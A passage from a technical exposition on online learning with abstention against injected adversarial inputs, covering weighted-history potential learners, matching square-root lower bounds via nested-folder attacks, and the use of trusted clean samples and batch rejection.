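Blanchard and colleagues also lowered the rate against adaptive attackers for linear rules in $p$ dimensions to $\sqrt T$ times a factor of order $p^5\log^5 T$. For half-planes, this improves on $T^{2/3}$ only in very long runs, because the factor alone is about 16 million for a million rounds. For VC dimension 1 and rectangles, the 2023 algorithms still have better guarantees against adaptive attackers because their logarithmic factors are much smaller. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) proves sublinear bounds for linear rules that hold even when the labels are arbitrary, with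 mistakes measured relative to the best rule in the class.

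## Is there one method that works for every learnable class?

If the attacker is oblivious, one algorithm works for every class of finite VC dimension $d$. Blanchard and colleagues used it to prove the $\sqrt{dT}$ bound in November 2026. It relies only on shattering, so it needs no tree ordering, rectangle sides or certificates. The potential for a known distribution also relies only on shattering, but it uses fresh clean inputs, while this algorithm uses past inputs.

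### Free sets

A set of inputs from a labelled history is free if, for every possible labelling of the set, some function in the class produces that labelling and matches all the other labels in the history. The empty set is always free, because the target fits the whole history. The class shatters every free set, so no free set has more than $d$ members.

Suppose a threshold learner has seen 0.1 and 0.3 with label 0, and 0.8 and 0.9 with label 1. The sets {0.3} and {0.8} are each free, because without that input's label the threshold could lie on either side of it. The set {0.1} is not free, because the label of 0.3 determines the label of 0.1. The pair {0.3, 0.8} is not free either, because no threshold labels 0.3 with 1 and 0.8 with 0.

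Each free set of size $k$ gets the weight $\beta^k$, where $\beta$ is a small number that the learner chooses in advance. The weighted-history potential is the sum of these weights:

$$\hat\Theta_\beta(S) = \sum_{U \text{ free in } S} \beta^{|U|}.$$

In the threshold example, the potential is $1 + 2\beta$. The estimate that failed against repeated copies counted the same sets but divided by the total number of sets of that size. The potential omits this division, so another 900 copies of 0.1 leave it at $1 + 2\beta$.

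A second copy of 0.3 would lower the potential, because each copy determines the other's label. This doesn't break the method, because the learner never uses the potential to estimate anything about the clean distribution. In 2023, Goel and colleagues suggested that such counts might still measure progress after an attacker made them useless as estimates, but they described the problem for general classes as "wide open".

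### The rule

In each round the learner does the following:

1. It computes what the potential would be after adding the new input with label 0, and after adding it with label 1.
2. If both values exceed 3/4 of the current potential, it abstains.
3. Otherwise it answers with the label that gives the larger value.
4. It adds the input and its correct label to the history.

If the past labels determine the new label, the wrong label would give a potential of zero, so the learner answers correctly. If they do not determine it, the new input is free under either label, so both resulting potentials are at least $1 + \beta$. The learner therefore guesses only when the current potential is at least $\frac43(1+\beta)$.

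For thresholds, the potential never exceeds $1 + 2\beta$, which is too low for the learner to guess when $\beta$ is below 1/2. The learner then behaves exactly like the disagreement rule, which performs far better on thresholds than the new method's general guarantee.

### One file among a million folders

Suppose a tree node has a million children, exactly one of which has label 1. In the folder example, the learner knows that a file is in one of a million subfolders. The VC dimension is 1, and we set $\beta = 0.001$.

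After $m$ different subfolders with label 0, each is free on its own, because the file could be in it if its label were unknown. No two are free together, because they can't both contain the file. The potential is $1 + 0.001m$. If the next subfolder has label 0, the potential rises by 0.001. If it has label 1, that label determines all the earlier labels, so only the new subfolder is free and the potential falls to 1.001.

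| Subfolders seen, all labelled 0 | Potential | 3/4 of it | After label 0 | After label 1 | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 1.001 | 1.001 | abstains |
| 100 | 1.100 | 0.825 | 1.101 | 1.001 | abstains |
| 334 | 1.334 | 1.0005 | 1.335 | 1.001 | abstains |
| 335 | 1.335 | 1.00125 | 1.336 | 1.001 | answers 0 |
| 2,000 | 3.000 | 2.250 | 3.001 | 1.001 | answers 0 |

The learner abstains on the first 335 new subfolders, close to $1/(3\beta)$, and answers 0 from then on. It makes at most one mistake. If the 2,001st subfolder contains the file, the potential drops from 3 to 1.001, and every other subfolder's label is determined.

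The 2023 algorithm for VC dimension 1 behaves in almost the same way, but it needs to know that the class is a tree.

### Why sets of every size count

Now suppose there are ten files, each in its own top-level folder with a million subfolders. The VC dimension is 10. A free set can contain at most one subfolder from each top-level folder, and any such combination of subfolders labelled 0 is free as long as all ten files are missing. The potential is therefore the product of ten separate potentials.

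Let $\beta = 0.00316$, and suppose the learner has seen 1,000 subfolders labelled 0 in each top-level folder. Each of the ten factors in the potential is then about 4.16. Finding one file reduces one factor to about 1.003, which divides the potential by about four. The learner can therefore risk an answer, as it would if that top-level folder were the only one.

A potential that counted only single inputs would be a sum, and finding one file would reduce it by only 10%, from 32.6 to 29.5. A learner that required a 25% drop would therefore abstain, and it would keep abstaining in all ten folders, however many subfolders it saw.

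### Mistakes

The bound on mistakes comes from comparing how fast the potential can grow with how much it falls after a mistake.

**Growth.** Add one labelled input $z$ to a history $S$. Any free set in the longer history either leaves out $z$ or contains it. If it leaves out $z$, it was already free in $S$, because removing a label that the hypotheses must match can only make a set easier to shatter. If it contains $z$, the rest of the set was free in $S$. So each free set $U$ of the old history gives rise to at most two free sets in the new one: $U$ itself, with the same weight, and $U$ together with $z$, with $\beta$ times that weight. Hence

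$$\hat\Theta_\beta(S \text{ with } z) \le (1+\beta)\,\hat\Theta_\beta(S).$$

**Contraction.** As with a known distribution, a mistake cuts the potential to at most 3/4 of its old value.

The potential of an empty history is 1, and the empty set keeps it at 1 or more throughout. With $M$ mistakes in $T$ rounds,

$$1 \le \left(\tfrac34\right)^M (1+\beta)^{T-M}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M \le \frac{\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3) + \ln(1+\beta)}\,T.$$

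For small $\beta$ this is about $3.5\,\beta T$. When the clean distribution is known, the potential starts high and can only fall, so the limit on the learner's mistakes is set at the start and grows only logarithmically with $T$. Here the potential starts at 1 and every new input can raise it, so the limit increases as the rounds go on.

In Edelman and Goel's method, a single round could raise the potential by an amount of order $T^{k-1}$, so their rates got worse as the group size $k$ grew. In the newer method, a round multiplies the potential by at most $1+\beta$, whatever the sizes of the sets.

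The bound holds on every run and against any attacker, and an attacker can come close to it. Suppose the file lies deep in a tree of nested folders, and again $\beta = 0.001$. The attacker shows enough subfolders labelled 0 to make the learner start guessing, then shows the subfolder that contains the file, and repeats this at each level down. After the first level, each mistake takes 335 rounds, so the attacker causes about 2,985 mistakes in a million rounds, compared with the bound of 3,462.

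### Charged abstentions

Position $i$ in a complete history $S$ of $n$ labelled inputs is bad if the learner would abstain when the input there is removed and presented again at the end. Because the potential doesn't depend on the order of the history, whether a position is bad depends only on $S$ and $i$.

Let $S_{-i}$ be the history without position $i$, and let $P_i(0)$ and $P_i(1)$ be the potentials when that input returns with label 0 or 1. Let $W_i$ be the total weight of the free sets that contain position $i$, divided by $\beta$. The one-point inequality has a counterpart here:

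$$P_i(0) + P_i(1) \le \hat\Theta_\beta(S_{-i}) + (1+2\beta)\,W_i.$$

To see why, take a set of positions other than $i$. If the set is free when the input has label 0 or label 1, it is also free when the input is absent. If it is free under both labels, it stays free when we add position $i$, so $W_i$ accounts for the second time it is counted. The extra $2\beta W_i$ comes from the free sets that contain position $i$, which appear in both potentials because they are free whichever label the input has.

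If position $i$ is bad, the left side is more than $\frac32\hat\Theta_\beta(S_{-i})$. So $(1+2\beta)W_i$ is more than half of $\hat\Theta_\beta(S_{-i})$, which by the growth bound is at least $\hat\Theta_\beta(S)/(1+\beta)$. Every bad position therefore has a large $W_i$. But a free set has at most $d$ members, so its weight appears in at most $d$ of the $W_i$, and

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i \le \frac d\beta\,\hat\Theta_\beta(S).$$

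Dividing this sum by the least that a bad position can contribute gives

$$\text{number of bad positions} \;\le\; B = \frac{2d(1+2\beta)(1+\beta)}{\beta}.$$

This limit doesn't depend on the length of the history or on how many inputs the attacker injected. In the example with one file and $\beta = 0.001$, $B$ is 2,006, while the number of bad positions never exceeds 335.

The last step turns this count into a probability. An oblivious attacker has fixed all its injections in advance. When the $i$-th clean input arrives, we can reorder the history to put the injected inputs first and the $i$ clean ones after them. The learner abstains exactly when the last position is bad. By exchangeability, each of the $i$ clean positions is equally likely to be bad, with probability at most $B/i$. Summing this bound over the run gives at most order $\frac d\beta \log T$ expected charged abstentions.

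### What the argument needs

As in the threshold bound, the last step uses only the random order of the clean inputs. The guarantee therefore also covers cases such as a fixed archive of documents that arrives in shuffled order, with an attacker's documents inserted among them. It doesn't cover clean inputs that drift over time, because the later ones differ systematically from the earlier ones.

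The attacker must be oblivious because the injected inputs have to stay the same when we reorder the clean ones. Otherwise, the rule can fail badly. Suppose clean inputs are uniform over a million subfolders, none of which contains the file, and an adaptive attacker injects a copy of each clean input right after it arrives. Each copy determines the label of the original, so no past input is ever free and the potential returns to 1. The learner abstains on every new subfolder, making about 393,000 charged abstentions in 500,000 clean rounds, compared with at most 335 if the attacker had injected nothing. An oblivious attacker can't do this because it would have to know in advance which subfolders will appear.

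### The bounds in numbers

With $d = 10$ and $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ rounds, $\beta = \sqrt{d/T}$ is 0.00316 and the mistake bound is 10,856. The limit on bad positions is $B = 6{,}385$, so the proof allows the learner to abstain on each of the first 6,384 clean inputs and with probability $B/i$ after that. If every round is clean, this adds up to about 38,700 abstentions. Together the two bounds come to about 5% of the rounds.

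Other values of $\beta$ exchange one kind of error for the other:

| $\beta$ | Mistakes, at most | Expected charged abstentions, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 347 | 522,000 |
| 0.001 | 3,462 | 98,500 |
| 0.00316 | 10,856 | 38,700 |
| 0.01 | 33,432 | 14,800 |
| 0.1 | 248,857 | 2,400 |

The sum of the two bounds is smallest near $\beta = 0.0058$, where it is about 43,000. A learner that knew the clean distribution could keep the total near 416.

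The guarantee is weak for short runs. With $d = 10$ and $\beta = \sqrt{d/T}$, the two bounds add up to about 35% of the rounds when $T$ is 10,000, and to about 0.2% when $T$ is a billion.

Calculating the potential directly is as impractical as it was for a known distribution, because a history of a million inputs has about $2.8 \times 10^{53}$ subsets of size ten.

### Giving older inputs more weight

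The logarithm in the abstention bound comes from adding up $B/i$ over the whole run. Blanchard and colleagues removed it by letting the weight of each past input grow with age. In round $t$, an input from round $u$ has the weight

$$\lambda_{u,t} = \beta\left(1 + (t-u)\frac{\beta}{d}\right),$$

and the weight of a free set is the product of its members' weights. With $\beta = \sqrt{d/T}$, an input's weight rises by exactly $1/T$ per round. For $d = 10$ and a million rounds, it starts at 0.003 and can reach about 1.

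An old input whose label is still free now contributes more to the potential, so a mistake that would settle its label causes a larger drop. The learner therefore abstains less when a wrong answer would settle the labels of old inputs. In the example with one file and $\beta = 0.001$, suppose that one round in 100 brings a new subfolder, and in the other 99 the attacker repeats an input whose label every hypothesis agrees on. The learner still abstains on the first 335 subfolders with equal weights, but on only the first 72 with age weights, because by then the earlier subfolders are up to 7,200 rounds old and count for much more.

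The proof compares the actual order of the clean inputs with the order after swapping the newest input with an earlier one. If the newest input causes an abstention, then after the swap the free sets containing it account for a noticeable share of the potential, and this share is larger the earlier the input is placed. Since each free set has at most $d$ members, these shares sum to at most $d$ over all inputs. Therefore, when the shares are larger, fewer inputs can cause an abstention.

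As a result, the chance of abstaining on the $i$-th clean input falls from order $d/(\beta i)$ to order $(d/(\beta i))^2 + d/i$. For $d = 10$, $\beta = 0.00316$ and the 100,000th clean input, these expressions are 3.2% and 0.11%, before constant factors. The full guarantee, for $\beta$ up to 1/4, is

$$\text{mistakes} \le \frac{2\beta}{\ln(4/3) + 2\beta}\,T, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{charged abstentions}] \le C\left(\frac d\beta + d\ln\left(1 + \frac{\beta T}{d}\right)\right),$$

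where $C$ is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Because the weights grow, one round can now multiply the potential by up to $e^{2\beta}$, which roughly doubles the mistake bound. With $d = 10$ and a million rounds, it rises from 10,856 to about 21,500. Without a value for $C$, we can't tell whether the age weights improve the total at that length. They do improve it in sufficiently long runs.

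### The trade-off, and the earlier rate

Setting $\beta$ proportional to $T^{\alpha-1}$ gives, for every $\alpha$ from 0 up to but not including 1,

$$\text{mistakes of order } T^\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{expected charged abstentions of order } d\,T^{1-\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the bound on abstentions is trivial, because a learner that always abstains also meets it. The range excludes $\alpha = 1$ because the term $d\ln(1+\beta T/d)$ would then exceed order $d$. The bound isn't needed there, since a learner that always answers makes at most $T$ mistakes and never abstains. Setting $\beta = \sqrt{d/T}$ makes both kinds of error of order $\sqrt{dT}$, provided $T$ is at least $16d$.

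Yu and Blanchard proved the $T^{3/4}$ rate in February 2026 by combining the advice of many learners, each with a different guess about which past inputs were clean. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1/3, their method allowed order $T^{3\alpha}$ mistakes and order $d^2 \log^{5/3}(T)\,T^{1-\alpha}$ charged abstentions. Ignoring the factors in $d$ and $\log T$, the two bounds are equal at $\alpha = 1/4$.

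The difference is large in runs of practical length. To keep mistakes to order $\sqrt T$, or about 1,000 in a million rounds, the February result needed charged abstentions of order $T^{5/6}$, or 100,000, before the factors in $d$ and $\log T$. The November result needs only $d\sqrt T$, which is 10,000 for $d = 10$. Including the extra factors weakens the February bound even more. With $d = 10$, $\alpha = 1/4$ and a constant of 1, it exceeds the total number of rounds until $T$ reaches about $10^{19}$.

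## Why must errors grow with the square root of the number of rounds?

A learner that doesn't know the clean distribution cannot guarantee fewer than order $\sqrt T$ errors on every class of VC dimension 1, even against an oblivious attacker. Edelman and Goel proved this in February 2026 with an infinite version of the earlier folder example, in which a folder has label 1 if it contains a certain file.

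Each hypothesis corresponds to a path down from the root and assigns label 1 to the folders on the path and 0 to all others. The class shatters no two folders, because an outer folder can't have label 0 while one inside it has label 1, and two folders can't both have label 1 if neither contains the other.

### The attack

For a run of a million rounds, the attacker prepares everything before the first round:

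1. It starts at the root and picks 1,000 subfolders. It chooses one of them at random to contain the file, moves into that one, and repeats this until it is 1,000 levels down.
2. It divides the run into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds, one block per level.
3. It makes the inputs in each block independent, uniform draws from that level's 1,000 subfolders, of which exactly one has label 1.
4. It chooses one block at random to be clean and makes that block's distribution the clean distribution. It injects the inputs in the other 999 blocks.

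Every block contains random draws from its own level, so the inputs and labels look the same whichever block is clean. Even after the last round, the learner has no evidence about which block was the clean one.

### Counting the errors

Within a block, the learner knows the label of any subfolder it has already seen. Once the subfolder with label 1 has appeared, it also knows that all the others have label 0. The learner is therefore uncertain only in rounds where a subfolder appears for the first time and the one with label 1 has not appeared earlier.

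For any subfolder with label 0, the probability that it or the subfolder with label 1 appears in the block is $1 - (1 - 2/1000)^{1000}$, or 86.5%, and each is equally likely to appear first. So each of the 999 subfolders with label 0 has a 43.2% chance of appearing before the subfolder with label 1 does and causing an uncertain round. Including the subfolder with label 1, a block has about 433 uncertain rounds on average.

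In an uncertain round, the learner has three options:

- If it abstains, the abstention counts with probability 1/1,000, because that is the chance that the block is clean.
- If it answers 0, it errs with probability at least 1/1,000. The subfolder with label 1 is equally likely to be any of those it hasn't ruled out, so the risk rises to 1/500 once it has ruled out half of them.
- If it answers 1, it is even more likely to be wrong, except in the very rare case where only one subfolder remains.

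Whatever the learner does, each uncertain round adds at least 1/1,000 to the learner's expected errors. There are 433 such rounds in each of 1,000 blocks, so the total is at least about 433. Edelman and Goel's proof uses a simpler count, which gives about 200.

The disagreement rule achieves the minimum. It abstains about 433,000 times, but only the 433 or so abstentions in the clean block count. A learner that answers 0 whenever it is unsure makes one mistake in each block where the subfolder with label 1 appears, about 632 in total.

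These mistakes don't help the learner later. Each one reveals which subfolder contains the file, but in the next block the learner faces the same question one level down, again with no information about the answer.

The total is only 0.04% of all rounds. But the run has just 1,000 clean inputs, and the disagreement rule abstains on 43% of them.

The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the learner, since the same random procedure works against every learner. Because 433 is an average over the attacker's random choices, for every learner there is some fixed path and clean block on which it does at least that badly.

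### Why the blocks number about $\sqrt T$

With fewer, longer blocks, a guess is less likely to be wrong but an abstention is more likely to count. With more, shorter blocks, the reverse is true. For a million rounds, with as many subfolders per level as there are rounds in a block, the two simple policies have these expected errors:

| Blocks | Rounds per block | Mistakes if it answers 0 when unsure | Charged abstentions if it abstains when unsure |
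|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 63 | 4,324 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 632 | 433 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 6,340 | 44 |

The learner can keep its errors low against the first attack by answering and against the last by abstaining, but neither policy keeps errors low in the middle case. In general, the attacker does best when the number of blocks and their length are both about $\sqrt T$. Either choice then carries a risk of about $1/\sqrt T$ in a constant fraction of the $T$ rounds.

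### What knowing the clean distribution changes

A learner that knew the clean distribution would know which 1,000 subfolders the clean inputs come from. It could abstain without penalty in every other block, and in the clean block it could answer 0 until it saw a label of 1. It would make at most one mistake in the whole run, instead of at least 433 expected errors. To do this, it needs only the clean block's number, which takes about ten bits to write down.

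A learner that doesn't know the distribution can still make few mistakes if nobody injects inputs. On this class, it can answer 1 if the new folder is or contains a folder already seen with label 1, and 0 otherwise. It errs only when the new folder has label 1 and lies deeper than every earlier folder with that label. If all inputs are clean, they are exchangeable, so the probability of an error on the $n$-th input is at most $1/n$. Summed over a million rounds, this gives at most 14.4 expected mistakes.

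Injections do little harm if the learner knows the distribution. Over a billion rounds with VC dimension 1, the potential-based learner makes at most 72 mistakes and two expected charged abstentions, while the folder attack forces about 13,700 errors on a learner that doesn't know the distribution. The $\sqrt T$ rate requires both injections and an unknown distribution.

### Fewer mistakes for more abstentions

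A bound on the total leaves open whether a learner could make very few mistakes, perhaps of order $\log T$, by accepting somewhat more than $\sqrt T$ charged abstentions. Yu and Blanchard ruled this out. They proved that for a tree class of VC dimension 1, every learner and every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, some oblivious attacker causes either

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mistakes}] \ge \frac{T^\alpha}{32} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{charged abstentions}] \ge \frac{T^{1-\alpha}}{2}.$$

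For example, if a learner averages less than one mistake against every attacker over a million rounds with $\alpha = 1/4$, then it must average at least 15,800 charged abstentions against some attacker.

Their attacker works out in advance how the particular learner will behave. Suppose the learner's expected charged abstentions never exceed 500, whatever oblivious attacker it faces. The attacker proceeds level by level:

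1. It considers random subfolders of the current folder, all with label 0 so far. The learner has to allow for the possibility that these are clean inputs and that every remaining round will be clean too. It can therefore abstain at most 500 more times on average, and in at least one of the next 1,000 rounds its chance of abstaining is at most 1/2.
2. The attacker uses four million subfolders per folder, so the input in that round repeats an earlier one with probability at most 1/4. This leaves a chance of at least 1/4 that the learner answers on a new subfolder. The attacker fixes a sequence of subfolders without such a repeat for which the learner answers with at least that probability.
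3. The learner must give at least one of the two answers with probability 1/8 or more, and the attacker makes that answer wrong. If it is 0, the attacker puts the file in the new subfolder. If it is 1, the attacker puts the file in a subfolder that hasn't appeared.
4. The attacker moves into the folder with the file and starts again.

Each level takes at most 1,000 rounds, so the attacker gets through 1,000 levels and causes at least 125 expected mistakes. The theorem guarantees only 31 because its constants are looser.

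Edelman and Goel's attack has one clean block, but here the attacker can inject every input. The learner still has to answer, because it can't rule out that the clean inputs have begun.

### More files, higher VC dimension

In November 2026, Blanchard and colleagues extended the lower bound to every VC dimension $d$ by running copies of the folder attack in parallel. Each of $d$ files has its own tree, as in the earlier example with ten files, and the class has VC dimension $d$.

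Each block now covers one level in all the trees at once. One block is clean, and the trees have to share it because the model has a single clean distribution. With ten trees and a million rounds, the attacker can use 316 blocks of 3,160 rounds, with 316 subfolders per tree at each level. By the same count as before, each tree has about 137 uncertain rounds in each block. Each uncertain round adds at least 1/316 to the expected errors, for a total of about 1,370 across all trees and blocks.

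This is $\sqrt{10}$ times the total for one tree. Finding one file doesn't help the learner find the other nine, but the total is less than ten times as large because the attacker has to split the same million rounds among ten trees and gets through fewer levels in each.

The general theorem covers the trade-off as well. For $T \ge 32$ and any whole number $A$ from 1 to $T/32$, there is a class of VC dimension $d$ for which every learner faces some oblivious attacker that causes either more than $A$ expected charged abstentions or

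$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mistakes}] \ge \frac{1}{1024}\min\left\{\frac{dT}{A},\, T\right\}.$$

Choosing $A$ close to $\sqrt{dT}$ gives a bound on the total, for every $d$ from 1 to $T/1024$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{mistakes} + \text{charged abstentions}] \ge \frac{\sqrt{dT}}{1024}.$$

The constant is very conservative. Over a million rounds, the formula guarantees about one error for $d = 1$ and three for $d = 10$, whereas the direct counts give 433 and 1,370.

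### Where the upper and lower bounds meet

Against oblivious attackers, the lower bound matches the weighted-history learner's guarantee of order $\sqrt{dT}$ whenever $d \le T/1024$, so no guarantee that depends only on $d$ and $T$ can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The trade-offs between mistakes and charged abstentions match too. For each fixed $0 \le \alpha < 1$, a learner that keeps mistakes to order $T^\alpha$ can't guarantee charged abstentions of lower order than $\min(dT^{1-\alpha}, T)$.

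The constants still differ widely. For $d = 10$ and a million rounds, the guarantee for the version with equal weights allows about 43,000 errors, about 30 times the 1,370 that the parallel attack forces.

The lower bounds also hold against adaptive attackers, because they can do anything an oblivious attacker can. For VC dimension 1, the 2023 algorithm has a guarantee of order $\sqrt{T \log T}$ against adaptive attackers, so the upper and lower bounds differ by only a logarithmic factor.

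### Which classes are this hard

The theorems show that some class of each VC dimension forces this many errors, not that every class does. Thresholds also have VC dimension 1, but the disagreement rule makes only about $2\ln T$ errors on them. Intervals are much easier than the tree class too, despite their higher VC dimension. The learner that compares neighbouring labels makes at most about 60 expected errors on them in a million rounds. Edelman and Goel conclude that VC dimension alone doesn't determine whether a learner can reach logarithmic rates without knowing the clean distribution.

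The tree class may look artificial, but some familiar classes contain copies of it. Half-planes are an example. For each number $a$, take the rule that gives label 1 to the points $(x, y)$ with $y \ge ax + a^2$. For each interval from $r$ to $s$, take the point $(-(r+s), -rs)$. At this point,

$$y - ax - a^2 = -(a-r)(a-s),$$

so the rule gives it label 1 exactly when $a$ lies between $r$ and $s$. Points for nested intervals therefore behave like nested folders, with $a$ as the file. The attacker can run the same attack with these points, so order $\sqrt T$ errors are unavoidable for half-planes as well.

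The attacker can also build the tree for rectangles in the plane. It can place a folder's subfolders along a falling diagonal, and put each subfolder's own subfolders in a tiny square just above and to the right of that subfolder. A rectangle with a fixed lower left corner can then contain exactly the points on one path.

These copies require very precise numbers. A thousand levels with 1,000 subintervals each would take about 10,000 binary digits, but a 64-bit number can hold only six levels. For simple rules stored on a computer, the attack would run out of levels long before it caused hundreds of errors.

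The construction also requires the attacker to inject 99.9% of the inputs. If at least half the inputs had to be clean, the attacker could use only two blocks of equal length, and a learner that answered 0 when unsure would make at most two mistakes. It therefore doesn't show that an attacker with a limited share of the stream could force order $\sqrt T$ errors.

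## How much does a trusted sample of clean inputs help?

Many deployed systems start with data that someone has already checked. For example, the developer of a spam filter may have thousands of ordinary messages from before any spammer knew about the filter. A learner with such a sample has more information about the clean distribution than one without it, but less than one given the exact distribution.

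A single trusted input would help as much against the folder attack as knowing the clean distribution, because it would show which level the clean inputs come from. A guarantee for every class and every clean distribution takes far more data.

### Estimating very small probabilities

The learner could run the 2023 algorithm with estimated shattering probabilities, but these can be as small as $T^{-d}$. Detecting an event that rare by drawing separate groups of $d$ clean inputs would take about $T^d$ groups.

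Yu and Blanchard instead use each trusted input in many groups. They estimate the $k$-th shattering probability, $\rho_k$, as the fraction of all groups of $k$ trusted inputs that the version space shatters. For intervals, suppose the inputs labelled 0 so far leave 10,000 gaps of equal probability. Then $\rho_2$, the chance that two new inputs share a gap, is 0.0001. If the learner split 1,000 trusted inputs into 500 separate pairs, it would most likely find no pair that shares a gap. But the same inputs form 499,500 overlapping pairs, and about 50 of them share a gap, enough to estimate $\rho_2$ to within about 15%.

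The estimate can also be unreliable when groups overlap. In one class, a special input can have either label and at most one other input has label 1. This class shatters a pair only if the pair contains the special input. If that input has probability 0.00005, $\rho_2$ is again 0.0001. About 95% of samples of 1,000 inputs don't contain it and give an estimate of 0. A sample that contains it once has 999 shattered pairs, which makes the estimate 20 times too high.

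Yu and Blanchard proved that this can't happen if the shattering probabilities fall slowly enough from one level to the next. With $N$ trusted inputs, the estimate of $\rho_k$ is reliable if each probability up to level $k$ is well above $k^2/N$ times the one before it. In the example with the special input, $\rho_2/\rho_1$ is 0.0001 and $k^2/N$ is 0.004, so the condition fails. The condition is conservative, because the interval example fails it too.

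### Choosing a level that the sample can measure

The learner uses this condition to choose its level. It has a precision parameter $\varepsilon$, and in each round it does the following:

1. It finds the highest level $k$ such that every estimate from level 1 to level $k$ is more than $\varepsilon$ times the one before.
2. If both labels would keep at least 90% of the estimate of $\rho_k$, it abstains. Otherwise it answers with the label that keeps more.
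3. It removes the hypotheses that disagree with the revealed label.

Once the estimate of $\rho_1$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the learner follows the disagreement rule for the rest of the run.

With this choice of level, the estimates up to level $k$ are reliable because none of them drops too sharply. The next estimate does drop sharply, so $\rho_{k+1}$ is at most about $\varepsilon$ times $\rho_k$, and abstentions on clean inputs are therefore rare by the one-point inequality. The 90% cut-off allows for estimates that are off by up to 20%. If both labels keep 90% of the estimate, they keep at least $0.9 \times 0.8/1.2$, or 60%, of the true value, which is the cut-off from 2023.

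An estimate from a single sample can still be far off by chance. The learner therefore divides the trusted inputs into blocks, computes the estimate in each block and takes the median, which is far off only if about half the block estimates are. The number of blocks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of estimates that must all be accurate.

Against an oblivious attacker, blocks of $2000d^2/\varepsilon$ inputs are large enough, and $8\log(dT/\varepsilon)$ blocks are enough. The guarantee is

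$$\text{mistakes} < 5d^2\log\frac1\varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{charged abstentions}] \le 18\,\varepsilon T.$$

Yu and Blanchard state this for a learner that can somehow identify the first clean rounds of the stream, which they treat as essentially the same as having the sample in advance.

The proof counts mistakes level by level, as the proof for the 2023 algorithm does. The total is about $4.75(d^2+d)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which is slightly more than the stated bound when $d$ is below 19.

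The trusted inputs don't need labels. If they have labels, the learner must not use them to narrow the version space, because the estimates are reliable only for version spaces that don't depend on the sample. An attacker that watches the learner's answers might also make the version space depend on the sample, though an oblivious attacker can't.

### Tens of billions of inputs

For $d = 10$ and a million rounds, the proven bounds are as follows, using the sum from the proof for mistakes.

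| $\varepsilon$ | Trusted inputs | Mistakes, at most about | Expected charged abstentions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.3 billion | 2,400 | 180,000 |
| 0.001 | 37 billion | 3,600 | 18,000 |
| 0.0001 | 406 billion | 4,800 | 1,800 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the learner needs 185 blocks of 200 million inputs each, which is 37,000 times as many inputs as there are rounds. Its two error bounds then add up to about 21,600, compared with about 43,000 for the weighted-history learner, which has no trusted data.

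The proof behind these constants wasn't designed to keep them small, and the interval example suggests that much smaller samples can work. A later learner by Blanchard and colleagues supports this. It computes the potential from 2026 in each block, before and after adding each possible label, and averages the resulting ratios over the blocks. For $d = 10$ and a million rounds, it makes at most 2,141 mistakes. Blocks of about 4,400 inputs, instead of 200 million, are enough to bring the main term of its abstention bound down to 18,000. We can't work out the total sample size, because the required number of blocks contains an unspecified constant. That number also grows with a second measure of the class's complexity, which has to be finite.

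### Sorting a whole batch at once

A system that processes inputs in batches can use the batch as evidence. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) gave a learner a clean training set of $n$ correctly labeled inputs and an unlabeled test set of $n$ inputs that an attacker may have altered in any way. The learner may reject individual test inputs, but it must limit both the share of test inputs it labels wrongly and the share of clean inputs it would reject. Rejecting an attacker's input carries no penalty, as in the online model.

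Seeing the whole test set matters because an attacker who finds one input that the learner gets wrong can submit that input thousands of times. A learner that judges each input separately would repeat the error every time.

Goldwasser and colleagues give an example with intervals. Suppose all 10,000 training inputs have label 0, and the learner rejects every gap between them that contains more than 100 of the 10,000 test inputs and answers 0 elsewhere. The true interval, where the label is 1, lies inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most 100 errors, or 1% of the test set. The learner can reject at most 99 gaps. Even if the attacker fills the 99 widest, they cover only about 5.6% of the clean distribution on average.

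Their general algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. It fits a rule $h$ from the class to the training set.
2. It looks for another rule $c$ in the class that agrees with $h$ on the training set but disagrees with it on more than a share $e$ of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
3. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which $c$ and $h$ disagree, and searches again.
4. If it finds none, it labels the remaining inputs with $h$.

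The target agrees with $h$ on the training set. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $e$ of the remaining test inputs, the target would qualify as $c$ and the search would continue. So when the search stops, the error rate is at most about $e$.

After each successful search, the learner rejects more than a share $e$ of the test set, so there are fewer than $1/e$ such searches. Two rules that agree on $n$ clean training inputs disagree on only about $d/n$ of the clean distribution, up to logarithmic factors. The learner therefore rejects about $d/(en)$ of clean inputs in total. Setting $e = \sqrt{d/n}$ makes both rates of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee a better order. Without an attacker, ordinary learning achieves about $d/n$.

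A rate of $\sqrt{d/n}$ over $n$ test inputs amounts to about $\sqrt{dn}$ errors. The online guarantee against an oblivious attacker is of the same order, $\sqrt{dT}$, and requires no trusted data. The online learner receives a label after every round, so a repeated input can't cause a second error, while the batch learner never receives test labels. The batch guarantee also covers a stronger attacker, which knows the training set, the target and the fitted rule $h$ before choosing the test inputs.

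Goldwasser and colleagues also used images of handwritten letters to test a variant that ignores the labels. This variant looks for two rules that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. In one experiment they repeated misclassified letters many times in the test set, and in another they trained the system only on lower-case letters and added capitals to the test set. The variant labelled the letters it accepted with high accuracy, and most of the letters it rejected were repeats or capitals.

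The batch approach works better for a moderation system that reviews a day's images overnight than for a car that must react at once. Goldwasser and colleagues also advise against it where the training data underrepresents a group of people, because that group could face most of the rejections.

In 2021 Kalai and Kanade studied a version of the batch problem in which, according to Blanchard and colleagues, every abstention incurs a fixed penalty, as in Chow's model. Rejecting an attacker's inputs is then no longer penalty-free.

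### Accepting or rejecting the batch as a whole

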